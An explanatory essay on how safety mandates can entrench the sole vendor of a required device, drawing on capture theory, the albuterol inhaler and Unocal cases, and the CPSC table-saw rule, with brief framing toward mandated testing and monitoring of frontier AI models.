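# When a safety mandate entrenches the vendor of the required technology, and what that means for AI rules

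## How a required safety device creates a guaranteed market

A safety mandate is a legal rule that forbids the sale or use of a product unless it has a given safety function or device. Mandates put airbags into cars and electronic logs into trucks, and American regulators have considered one for table saws, which can carry a brake that stops the blade on contact with skin. A mandate also guarantees customers to whoever can supply the required device, though debate about such rules usually centers on injuries prevented and dollars added to the price. Competition makes the device cheap when many firms can supply it, but when only one can, the result is vendor lock-in, in which buyers must comply and cannot realistically change supplier.

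A law that requires frontier AI developers to test or monitor their models likewise creates customers for whoever sells the tests and monitoring software. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define them by a threshold of computing power.

Without a mandate, buyers who think a safety device costs more than it is worth to them can buy the main product without it. Under a mandate, refusing the device means going without the main product too, so the most a seller can charge for the device rises from the value of the device to the value of the whole purchase.

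### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people want a machine, and each would gain $500 from owning it, beyond its price. A safety device for the machine costs $100 to make. The most that buyers would pay for the device is spread evenly from $0 to $400, so half would pay more than $200 and a quarter more than $300. One firm sells the device, and no law requires it.

At a price of p dollars, a share 1 − p/400 of buyers buy the device, and the firm earns p − 100 on each sale. Its profit is 100,000 × (p − 100) × (1 − p/400), which peaks halfway between the $100 cost and the top valuation of $400. So the firm charges $250, sells to 37.5% of buyers and earns 37,500 × $150, or about $5.6 million.

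Now a law makes the device compulsory. Even buyers who see no use in it will pay up to $500, because otherwise they lose the machine. The firm charges $500, sells to all 100,000 buyers and makes a profit of $40 million. A higher price would reduce its profit. At $520, for example, it would lose the 5% of buyers who value the device at less than $20, and its profit would fall to $39.9 million.

If several firms sell interchangeable devices, each can win customers by charging less than the others, so the price falls towards $100. In the table, the buyers' net gain is what they get from the machine and the device together, minus what they pay for the device.

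| | Price | Buyers with the device | Vendors' profit | Buyers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate, one vendor | $250 | 37.5% | $5.6 million | $52.8 million |
| No mandate, several vendors | about $100 | 75% | about zero | $61.3 million |
| Mandate, one vendor | $500 | 100% | $40 million | $20 million |
| Mandate, several vendors | about $100 | 100% | about zero | $60 million |

Under the mandate everyone has the device whether it costs $100 or $500, so a regulator who counts only injuries will see no difference between one vendor and several. The total gain is also $60 million either way. As long as nobody gives up the machine, the sole vendor's higher price only moves $40 million from buyers to the vendor. Even with several vendors, the mandate has a small cost of about $1.3 million, because a quarter of the buyers pay $100 for something they value at less. Legislators accept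 that cost when they think buyers underrate the danger, or when the device also protects other people.

An environmental rule had an effect similar to a safety mandate's on the American market for asthma inhalers. In *Mandatory Infringement*, a law review article, Duan (2023) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2005 required inhalers of the drug albuterol to use propellants free of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). 3M held patents on the only approved CFC-free inhaler, so the rule forced the makers of the four generic inhalers on the market in 2006 to infringe or leave. Duan, who has asthma, found that his prescription cost eight times what he expected, and he estimates that the industry gained nearly a billion dollars a year.

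He argues more broadly that under a mandate, a patent holder's profit no longer depends on the invention's value. In the worked example, the vendor earns seven times as much after the law passes, though the device is no better. The vendor could rationally spend up to $34 million to get the law passed, and some of that money might otherwise have gone into improving the device.

### What the example leaves out

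Real buyers do not all gain the same $500. Some barely want the machine and would keep an old one or do without well before the price of the device reached $500. This keeps the vendor's price down, but it also turns part of the transfer into a loss that benefits no one, since people who drop out get neither the machine nor the protection. Duan reports that some low-income patients could no longer afford their inhalers.

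The example also has the vendor selling to many individuals, who can only accept the price or not buy. But vendors of safety equipment often sell to a few large manufacturers. A patent holder who faces one or a few dominant buyers cannot dictate the price, and the outcome depends on bargaining, as a 2025 article in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine, pointed out.

Scholars disagree about how such bargaining turns out. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, modelled a patent that covers one component of a complex product. The patent holder can threaten to obtain a court order against the use of the component, and that threat raises the royalty above a benchmark based on the value of the technology and the strength of the patent. They found the overcharge especially large for weak patents on minor features, which is a concern for safety devices because many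 are small parts of expensive products. Galetovic and Haber (2017), in *The Fallacies of Patent Holdup Theory*, reply that the theory fails its empirical tests and confuses holdup, in which one party exploits investments the other has already sunk, with ordinary monopoly pricing. The distinction is fair, but the $500 price doesn't depend on sunk investment. It follows from monopoly pricing once the law has removed the buyer's option to refuse, so the mandate problem would remain even if Galetovic and Haber were right about everything else.

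The example also leaves out the cost of invention. The $100 covers only manufacture, and a vendor may have spent years and many millions developing a device that nobody wanted to buy. Duan cites earlier scholars who welcome mandates because a guaranteed market rewards the firm that develops the technology. But the example also ignores competition over time. A $400 margin on a device that costs $100 to make ought to attract imitators, and if they can enter, the sole vendor's price will not last.

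### How regulators write the rule and check compliance

Whether imitators can enter the market depends partly on how the rule is worded. A design standard names the device or method a product must use, while a performance standard sets a test result the product must reach and leaves the method open. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, uses a water pipe as an example. If the rule says the pipe must withstand a certain pressure, it is a performance standard, and a manufacturer can use any material that passes. If it says the pipe must be copper of a given gauge and diameter, it is a design standard, and it excludes stainless steel however well steel performs.

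In its circular *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. It also suggests that agencies may accept more than one standard for the same requirement, partly to increase competition. Neither step guarantees a second supplier. If only one known device can pass the test, a performance standard has the same effect on the market as a design standard, at least until someone invents another device that passes.

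Someone must then establish that a device meets the rule. Under self-certification, which Carnahan and Phelps call a supplier's declaration of conformity, vendors declare compliance themselves. They consider it suitable where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish offenders and pull bad products from the market. Under third-party certification, an accredited outside body tests the product before the vendor may sell it as compliant. Another body accredits the laboratory or certifier by assessing its competence. The United States requires independent testing for children's products. Outside testing earns more confidence than self-certification but takes vendors more time and money.

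A standard can also be covered by standard-essential patents, which nobody who meets the standard can avoid using. According to the European Patent Office (EPO) in *Methodologies for FRAND determination* (2026), these patents gain their power once an industry has adopted a standard and invested in it, because switching to another technology may no longer be practical. Most standards bodies therefore ask participants who want their patented technology in a standard to make an irrevocable promise to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise does not fix a royalty, so when the parties disagree, a court may have to set one. The EPO found 20 disputes in which courts had done so. The European Commission proposed a public register and a conciliation procedure in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's page on the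 *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. Parliament has gone to court over the withdrawal.

A promise to license patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms binds only the patent holders who made it, which leaves a gap for safety mandates. OMB requires a policy of licensing patents royalty-free or at a reasonable royalty before a standard that includes patented technology can count as a voluntary consensus standard, the type that federal agencies must normally use. An agency that writes its own rule instead, or a legislature that requires a device by statute, gets no such promise unless it asks for one.

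### Four routes to lock-in

Exclusive rights, chiefly patents, let a vendor stop imitators in court. Duan explains that these rights matter more under a mandate because a patent reserves only one way of doing something, while a regulation can rule out the other ways. Either alone leaves room for competition, but the two together may not. The combination is also hard to undo, because courts and regulators can each leave the problem to the other.

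An approval bottleneck arises when a device needs a certificate or a place on an official list and few devices have one. A rival with a lawful, working design may then be unable to sell it. 3M's strength came partly from the patents on its inhaler and partly from that inhaler being the only CFC-free one with American approval. Third-party certification makes bottlenecks more likely, because rivals cannot enter the market faster than certifiers can test their devices. Self-certification largely removes the wait, but it lets in some devices that do not work.

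Scale shuts out rivals when the fixed costs are too large for a small firm to spread over its sales. Suppose each vendor in the worked example must spend $10 million on tooling, testing and insurance before it sells anything. That comes to $100 a unit for a sole vendor and $400 a unit for four vendors with equal shares, who would only break even at a price of $500. Competition would push the price well below that, so the market would probably settle at two or three firms even without a patent.

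Switching costs tie buyers to the seller they have already chosen. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) says they arise when a buyer has made an investment specific to the current seller, such as learning a software package, and would have to repeat it with a new one. Sellers respond by charging little for the first sale and more for later ones, as when they sell printers below cost to people who must then buy the ink. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* accepts that competition for the first sale can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but Klemperer notes that most models show higher profits and lower welfare, while convincing field evidence is scarce. A mandate with a deadline probably makes the problem worse, because everyone buys at about the same time and a later entrant finds few uncommitted customers.

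### Two complaints that people confuse

Critics of mandates make two accusations that sound alike. One is that the rule enriches the vendor, which sells the means of compliance. The other is that it protects regulated incumbents, the established firms that must obey it, from smaller rivals.

A problem in Milton Friedman's textbook *Price Theory*, which the newsletter Price Theory Palooza reprinted as *PTP #11*, presents a version of the confusion, an argument that carmakers are irrational to oppose compulsory safety belts. According to the argument, every car buyer must now buy belts from the carmaker, so the carmakers have "captive customers". Friedman asks under what conditions the argument is valid.

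In the worked example, a firm gains from the seat belt rule if it alone can make the belts. Once every car must have them, that firm can charge for access to a car, not just for a belt. Competing carmakers don't gain in this way, because buyers compare the prices of whole cars, and a carmaker who overcharged for belts would lose the sale to one who did not. A carmaker with no rivals would gain little, because it could already charge what buyers would pay for the car, and the rule adds to its costs.

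Incumbents profit in a different way, from the fixed cost of compliance. If redesigning and testing a car to meet a rule costs $20 million, a company that sells a million cars pays $20 per car, while one that sells 5,000 pays $4,000. In *Why the Majors Love Mandates*, an opinion column in *The American Spectator*, Peters makes this complaint about airbags, stability control and similar equipment, which he thinks add about $2,500 to the price of a vehicle. That figure does not by itself support his argument, because a cost of $2,500 on every car falls on large and small makers alike. Only the part of the cost that does not vary with output favours large makers.

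The vendor and the incumbents can have directly opposed interests. California required low-emission gasoline in the warmer months, and the oil company Unocal held patents on it. The complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2003), which enforces American competition law, listed the major refiners that a jury had found to be infringing the patents: ARCO, Shell, Exxon, Mobil, Chevron and Texaco. The FTC put the royalty they owed at 5.75 cents a gallon, though Unocal's own economic expert expected 90% of it to reach drivers through higher pump prices. The FTC alleged that Unocal had gained its monopoly by misrepresentation. The case ended in 2005 with a consent order that stopped enforcement of the patents. The settlement also cleared the way for Chevron, one of the refiners, to buy Unocal.

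Sometimes the vendor and the incumbent are the same firm. The brand-name drug companies that lobbied the FDA against CFC inhalers were established manufacturers subject to the rule, and they also owned the technology that satisfied it. The rule removed rivals that made cheap generics.

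## Three views of what safety mandates do to suppliers

The drug companies that lobbied for the inhaler rule had a respectable cause, and they made a lot of money when they won. Economists and lawyers disagree about how typical their story is. Capture theorists hold that mandates tend to serve the firms that seek them. Supporters of mandates answer that markets supply too little safety, and that mandates correct the shortfall and create suppliers. Others think either can happen, depending on how the rule is drafted.

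### Rules that firms acquire

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. For much of the twentieth century, most economists had seen regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who repaired failing markets. Stigler started from the one resource that the state has and firms lack, the power to coerce. An industry can ask the state to use this power to pay it a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hamper substitutes and promote complements, or fix prices.

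Established firms have a reason to prefer other kinds of government help to cash, because cash attracts new firms that take a share of it. By Stigler's figures, American oil import quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Existing refiners could keep the quotas to themselves, but they would have had to share the cash with new refiners.

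Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. His point about complements also applies to vendors of safety equipment. When the law requires a vendor's device, the vendor is in a stronger position than a butter producer, because customers may not buy the main product without the device.

Stigler argues that voters put up with this because each must judge hundreds of policies through one occasional vote, and learning about any single policy takes more effort than it is worth to that voter. In the worked example, the mandate raises the sole vendor's profit by $34.4 million and costs the average buyer $328, so the vendor will hire lobbyists while hardly any buyer will read the bill. A politician who turns down ten industries makes ten organized opponents, and the people who benefit from the refusals may never notice.

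Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads by 1930. Every state limited truck weights by the early 1930s. If railroads had influenced these limits, the limits should have been tightest where rail hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. Data from 48 states matched all three predictions, and the three factors explained about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler admitted that his second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave weaker results.

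Stigler did not explain why so many of these rules come with an attractive public purpose. Bruce Yandle, an economist who went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. Yandle offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Regulators want to limit mistakes, enforcement work and trouble with legislators, so they like simple rules that treat everyone alike. Firms want protection from competition and new technology, and a carefully designed rule can provide it while the public sees only the good cause.

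Yandle's title, "Bootleggers and Baptists," comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers welcomed them because they shut down legal competition. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that a lasting rule needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a public justification, and the bootleggers provide money. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. For a safety mandate, the Baptists might be surgeons and injured users, whose sincerity is no evidence about what the patent holder expects to earn.

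Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, spelled out when a firm gains from a rule that also raises its own costs, which Stigler and Yandle did not. They considered a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. If the dominant firm tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices, it loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises their costs instead, they immediately cut output, the price rises, and the dominant firm profits even if no rival leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals "while being virtually costless to the predator".

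The strategy pays if the price the dominant firm can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. In their model that price goes up by

ΔMC ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, m is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and s measures how strongly the small firms' output does. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, d is 1 and s is 2. A rule that adds $40 a unit to the rivals' costs then raises the price by $20. If the rule costs the dominant firm $15 a unit, it gains $5 on each sale. If buyers are twice as sensitive to price, the price rises by only $13.33 and the firm loses.

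The formula also shows when the argument fails. A rule that adds the same $40 to every unit, whoever makes it, cannot raise the price by more than $40, so the dominant firm cannot gain. For a regulated incumbent to capture the rule, the rule must therefore affect firms' costs unequally. A patent has this effect because its owner pays only for manufacture, while its rivals also pay a royalty. Fixed costs can have it too. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak point out that the early models dealt with costs that vary with output, and they extend the theory to fixed costs, which are mostly what testing and certification impose.

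Capture theorists tend to prefer ordinary liability law to new rules. Yandle thought firms could not build a cartel around common law, because judges are somewhat unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise argues for leaving new technologies, including AI, to general law, since early rules can lock in early designs and entrench incumbents.

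### The objection from the rearview camera

From 2009 to 2012, Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays on Stigler's article, he calls Stigler's general claim false, even "a kind of fairy tale". One of his examples is the 2014 rule that put rearview cameras in all new cars. Officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, and the carmakers fought it. Sunstein says regulators issued rules like this because they believed the benefits exceeded the costs.

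A legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same truck weight limits that Stigler cites as evidence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that thinly populated states have longer rail hauls, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people there.

Sam Peltzman, who built on Stigler's theory in the 1970s, concedes much of this in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues. Industries often resist new regulation, he writes, perhaps more often than they seek it. But he separates the creation of a rule from its design and operation. Once a rule exists, the regulated industry will have a large say in how it works, and people who have adapted to it will defend it. In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, killed it, explaining that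 nearly every member had truckers and a Teamsters local in the district. Four years later, as president during high inflation, Ford revived the plan, and Congress had passed all of it by about 1980.

Peltzman's distinction saves much of the theory, but not Stigler's claim that it holds "as a rule". The camera example is weaker evidence about suppliers than it seems, because carmakers are the regulated incumbents and their opposition doesn't show what the camera makers wanted. Sunstein grants that companies that already offer a feature may seek a rule requiring everyone else to offer it. There is little evidence, however, that vendors regularly get such rules. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984), Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz applied the theory of rivals' costs to regulation and acknowledged that there was little decisive evidence. They added that one rule can both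 help consumers and enrich a group of producers. A vendor's lobbying for a mandate is therefore a reason to read the draft closely, but it doesn't show that the mandate is a bad idea.

### Rules that create suppliers

Supporters of mandates argue that buyers misjudge rare dangers and that other people bear part of the harm when things go wrong. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems, as information asymmetries and externalities, among the reasons for regulating. Another reason it lists is that regulation can make a fast-changing market predictable enough for long-term investment.

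Seat belts show how badly private choice can work. The Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, on a federal rule about automatic crash protection in cars, quotes a Senate committee's 1966 conclusion that voluntary safety standards had "largely failed". By the early 1980s every party accepted that belts would save many thousands of lives if worn. Cars already had them, and putting one on took a few seconds. Yet only 20% to 50% of motorists wore them even some of the time. The regulator's own studies attributed this to inertia, so it is hard to describe it as a considered judgment that belts were not worth the trouble.

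A less familiar argument, about supply, is that a mandate can create the market that capture theorists say it closes. Suppose the vendor in the worked example again has $10 million of fixed costs. Without a mandate, even a sole vendor earns at most $5.6 million above manufacturing cost, so no sensible firm would enter. Nobody would have the device, although three-quarters of buyers value it at more than the $100 it costs to make. With a mandate, there is room for two or three vendors. The fixed cost per device also falls with volume, from $267 if one firm sells 37,500 to $100 if it sells to everyone.

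Some rules go further and demand a result that industry cannot yet deliver, which is known as technology forcing. David Evans, writing for Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research organization, describes the American car emission rules of the 1970s this way. They were meant to make carmakers develop new devices, but did not specify which ones. Over the next two decades engineers turned to computers to control combustion. State of the Planet (2023), a Columbia University site, quotes the historian Ann Johnson's conclusion that high standards "did force the development of new technologies". She also thought the industry's opposition to such rules was usually temporary. Microprocessors were getting cheaper anyway and would surely have reached cars in some form, so it is hard to tell how much credit the rules deserve.

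Technology forcing may even hurt incumbents. Ashford and Hall (2018) argue that regulation can encourage radical innovation, especially from new entrants that displace established firms. The idea that rules can reshape the market for new technology goes back at least to Ashford, Ayers and Stone's *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (1985). If they are right, supporters of mandates can answer the complaint about lobbying by pointing out that incumbents also lobby against mandates. Carmakers opposed the rearview camera, and Justice White wrote in *State Farm* that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag for nearly a decade. Their motives include avoiding the cost and limiting liability, since a manufacturer that fits a safer device to one model makes it easier for someone hurt by another model to argue that the injury was preventable.

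Supporters also say that a patent monopoly exists with or without the mandate, so it is unfair to blame the mandate for it.

### The objection that buyers have already chosen

Miller and Yarborough (2017) argued against this view in *Oral Statement of Sofie E. Miller & Jacob Yarborough* to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American agency that was considering a rule on table-saw injuries. Saws with a blade brake had been on sale for over a decade, and many buyers still chose a cheaper saw even though everyone knows that a saw blade is dangerous. Miller and Yarborough saw no externality or hidden risk for a rule to correct. They warned that the rule was more likely to cause a market failure than to cure one, because it would give one company a monopoly.

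A mandate puts the device in every new machine but does not guarantee how many of those machines people will buy, which weakens the argument from guaranteed volume. The CPSC expected its proposal to cut demand for table saws by 14% to 38%, and some owners would keep older, less safe saws for longer.

Supporters can answer the first part of this objection fairly well. Users know that a blade cuts, but they may still misjudge a small yearly chance of losing a finger, and the seat belt figures suggest that people handle such chances poorly even when protection is free. The injured user also doesn't always bear the whole cost. Miller and Yarborough themselves point to workers' compensation and no-fault insurance as other ways of pricing injuries, and both spread the cost among people who never used the saw.

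The claim about patents is weaker, since the mandate doubles what the patent's owner can charge in the worked example. A better defence is that the extra money is mostly a transfer, and Miller and Yarborough accept that transfers do not count as a net cost in benefit-cost analysis. Someone who cares mainly about preventing severed fingers may think the higher price is worth paying.

Supporters who promise safer products and capture theorists who predict fewer firms can both be right about the same mandate. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples, the FDA's requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both may protect the public on balance. But large drug companies can bear the cost of approval far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks left the market after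 the reforms.

### Rules whose wording decides

People who care most about drafting start from this overlap. They focus on how a rule defines compliance, who does the testing, and on what terms rivals can license any patents.

Yandle provides some of the best support for this position, though he is usually cited for the capture view. He wrote in 1999 that the details of a regulation win over the bootleggers, who would never support a ban on Sunday drinking because they want fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. His main example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke, even if the plant cut its emissions by burning low-sulfur coal from the western states. Eastern mining interests with high-sulfur coal to sell celebrated alongside most environmental groups, while western miners and electricity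 customers lost out.

Yandle concluded that a firm with a patent on a technology is unlikely to support a performance standard. This suggests that legislators can test a vendor's motives by noticing which clause its lobbyists defend. A vendor that sincerely wants the safety result should be willing to accept a rule that lets other devices achieve it.

In the worked example, a law could name the sole vendor's device. Alternatively, it could require a safety result, accept any device that achieves it, and take effect only when a second supplier is ready or the patent holder has promised to license the patent on reasonable terms. Both laws would protect the same users once in force, but only the second would leave room for price competition. Supporters of mandates would mainly object that the second law would probably take effect later and that people would be injured in the meantime.

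Research on environmental rules gives this view some support. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed the literature and listed twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. They include performance standards, competition in the regulated industry, regulators who understand that industry well, and a technology policy that complements the rule. No single condition guarantees innovation, and innovation can occur when some are missing.

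Scholars disagree about how common flexible rules are. Taylor et al. (2005) report legal scholar David Driesen's argument that most traditional environmental regulation already sets a level of performance and lets firms meet it with any adequate technology. Yandle describes much the same body of law as a collection of technology and specification standards. The two accounts may differ partly because regulators derive some limits from what one known device can do. Such a limit is formally a performance standard, but firms can tell which device will meet it.

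### The objection that drafters are not free

Relying on good drafting is risky because interested parties help write the rules. Peltzman's reply to Sunstein applies here, since the details are where he expects industry to have influence. The economist Puller describes how some firms innovate and then press for stricter standards, while others do not innovate and press for looser ones. His example is Unocal, which did research on gasoline and tried to influence California's fuel standards. Setting a numerical limit does not prevent this. If a firm's product reaches 95% on some test and its nearest rival's reaches 90%, the firm has an incentive to recommend 95% as the pass mark.

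In Yandle's account, regulators who want fewer disputes will tend to require a specific device rather than a result. An inspector can see at a glance whether a scrubber is installed, but checking a result takes measurement and argument.

The reply is that vendors' customers can also influence the rules. Stigler expected a small occupation to have difficulty winning a licensing law if it worked for a single industry with few employers, because those employers could organize against the law. Many vendors of safety devices are in the same position, since they sell to a few large manufacturers whose lawyers read draft rules. Large customers can insist on a second supplier or a licence to the technology.

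Manufacturers will act for their own sake, however. Salop and colleagues modelled a contest in which the firms that gain from a rule must outbid the firms that lose. The winning rule maximized the profits of the whole industry, as a cartel's choice would have. Manufacturers and a vendor might therefore settle on a rule that suits them both and leaves consumers to pay. Careful drafting seems to need someone involved whose job is to consider the price.

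### Where the disagreement can be tested

The three camps expect different things when a regulator sets a required result and leaves the method open. Admirers of the 1970s emission rules think a demanding target is enough, because engineers will find several ways to meet it. Capture theorists expect the target to match a particular company's product. People who stress drafting want to know how many working designs exist when the deadline arrives, and whether one firm's patents cover them all.

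They also disagree about whether guaranteed demand concentrates supply. If the vendors in the worked example each had fixed costs of $1 million instead of $10 million, ten of them could share the 100,000 buyers and break even at $200, but a patent covering every workable design would leave only one vendor. A mandate brings in new customers but also adds testing costs, which burden small firms most, and theory alone cannot show which effect is larger. The number of suppliers and their prices in the years after a mandate would be better evidence.

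Whether a public body should approve the devices is a separate dispute. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The board that regulated American airlines had not let in a single new trunk carrier between its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote. Federal control over deposit insurance, by one estimate he cited, had cut the entry of new banks by 60%. On this evidence, a body that decides which devices may be sold benefits existing vendors by giving them a way to keep competitors out. Supporters of mandates have a good answer, which is that a buyer who cannot judge the danger probably cannot judge the device either. If vendors certify themselves, the same ignorance that justified the mandate could let them sell devices that do not work.

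A neutrally worded rule can still favor one technology, as the rule behind *State Farm* did at first. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required cars to protect occupants without any action by the occupants. The wording allowed any method, but the Supreme Court noted that the rule was "a de facto air bag mandate" because no other technology could comply. Within a year designers had proposed belts that fasten themselves, and NHTSA changed the rule to accommodate them. Air bags then had a competitor, as supporters of performance standards would have predicted.

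By 1981, though, carmakers planned to comply largely with automatic belts that people could easily detach and leave off. NHTSA decided it could not count on even a five-point rise in belt use and scrapped the requirement. The Court sent the decision back, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, which would have been a design standard.

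## Table saws: is a performance standard enough when one firm holds the patents?

As with crash protection in cars, engineers found more than one way to keep a table-saw blade from cutting off a finger. But SawStop, which sold the first saw with this protection, owned dozens of patents and sued rivals that had developed their own designs. Its founders had also asked the CPSC for a rule. The agency twice proposed a performance standard that required every new table saw to pass a cutting test, by any method the manufacturer chose. The case shows how far such a standard can keep a market open when one firm holds most of the patents.

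### How the saws detect a hand

A table saw's blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented the SawStop brake. *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* describes how it works. The saw puts a small voltage on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a hand on the blade changes the current, which triggers a brake that jams a piece of aluminum into the blade. The blade stops in less than five milliseconds, and its momentum carries it below the table. The user usually needs a bandage and a new brake cartridge, which costs about $95, and often needs a new blade. Wet wood and aluminum also conduct, so the saw has a bypass mode for cutting them.

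The REAXX saw from Bosch, the German toolmaker, also sensed contact, but it fired a small explosive charge that pulled the blade under the table without stopping it. This left the blade intact, and each $100 cartridge could be used twice. The Preventive Contact System from the Austrian company Felder reacts earlier. It detects an approaching hand through an electric field around the blade, then reverses the polarity of two electromagnets so that they repel each other and drive the blade down. Felder offered the system only on its most expensive sliding saw, which cost more than $25,000.

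The CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the agency's last and fullest version of the rule, reports staff tests of the SawStop and Bosch saws using a rubber probe wired to imitate the human body. In eleven runs on each saw, the SawStop blade cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into the probe and the Bosch blade cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm.

### From petition to withdrawal

Gass first tried to sell his invention to the established saw makers, but he negotiated for years without reaching an agreement, according to *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic*. In April 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned the CPSC to make such a system compulsory, and in 2004 they began selling their own saws. In July 2006 the agency voted to grant the petition, according to its *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report*. It published an advance notice in October 2011, a proposed rule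 in May 2017 and a revised proposal in November 2023.

Both proposals required that when a probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one meter per second, the cut be no deeper than 3.5 mm. The limit came from research by UL, a private standards organization, and not from SawStop's own product. UL found that cuts of up to 4 mm from the surface of the skin generally heal without complications, and staff subtracted 0.5 mm because the probe has no outer layer of skin. Gass, the petitioner, had some influence on the speed, since the CPSC relied partly on his 2012 analysis to argue that hands rarely move faster.

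Manufacturers could choose any detection system and any valid test method, and they would certify their own saws, so approval could not become a bottleneck. The main remaining sources of lock-in were exclusive rights and scale.

Other bodies considered similar rules. In 2012 a bill passed the California Assembly by 64 votes to 4. The Los Angeles Times' *Table-saw safety bill approved by California Senate panel* (2012) reported that it also passed a Senate committee, where the power tool industry objected that it would give Gass a monopoly. The bill never became law. UL held ballots in 2015 and 2016 on adding a similar test to its voluntary standard, and both failed despite support from CPSC staff.

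The Commission voted 3 to 1 to publish the 2023 proposal. Two years later, under new leadership, it dropped the rule. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), issued on August 20, the CPSC listed cost, consumer choice and competition among its reasons and objected to giving "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop has had a German owner since 2017. The withdrawal took effect on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025), and any future rule would have to start with a new proposal.

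No new federal proposal appears to have followed. Minnesota legislators introduced a House bill in April 2026 and an identical Senate bill in May, both with the 3.5 mm test. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still showed both in committee in June, after the session had ended. Because a new legislature takes office in 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### Where the benefit figures came from

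The CPSC expected the 2023 rule to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, its estimate of all the blade injuries that received medical treatment in 2017. Emergency departments treated about 26,501 people, and the CPSC used a statistical model to estimate that another 22,675 went to doctors' offices and clinics or were admitted directly to a hospital. The rule could affect that many injuries a year only after the new saws had replaced all the old ones, and a cabinet saw, the heaviest type, lasts about 24 years.

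In the same model, the injuries cost $3.97 billion, or about $80,000 each. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. Pain and suffering, estimated from jury awards in product liability cases, accounted for 69% of the total. Even if jury awards are an unreliable measure, medical bills and lost work alone came to about $1.2 billion a year.

To compare injury costs with the price of a saw, the agency divided those costs by the number of saws in use. For bench saws, the light, portable type that makes up nearly four-fifths of sales, the injury cost was $411 per saw per year. Over an expected life of ten years, discounted at 3% a year, that comes to $3,503. The costs of the rule included safety changes to the saw, replacement cartridges and blades, and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price.

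| | Bench saws | Contractor saws | Cabinet saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury cost per saw over its life | $3,503 | $5,750 | $12,865 |
| Cost of the rule per saw | $338 to $1,210 | $531 to $1,376 | $576 to $1,276 |
| Yearly sales under the rule | 220,000 to 419,000 | 55,000 to 70,000 | 46,000 to 51,000 |
| Net benefit from a year's sales | $504 million to $1,327 million | $241 million to $365 million | $536 million to $629 million |

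The bottom row adds up to the CPSC's headline estimate of net benefits, $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That range is somewhat too high on the agency's own assumptions, because the agency expected the technology to remove 90% of the cost of blade injuries but did the calculation as though it would remove all of it. At 90%, the range is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

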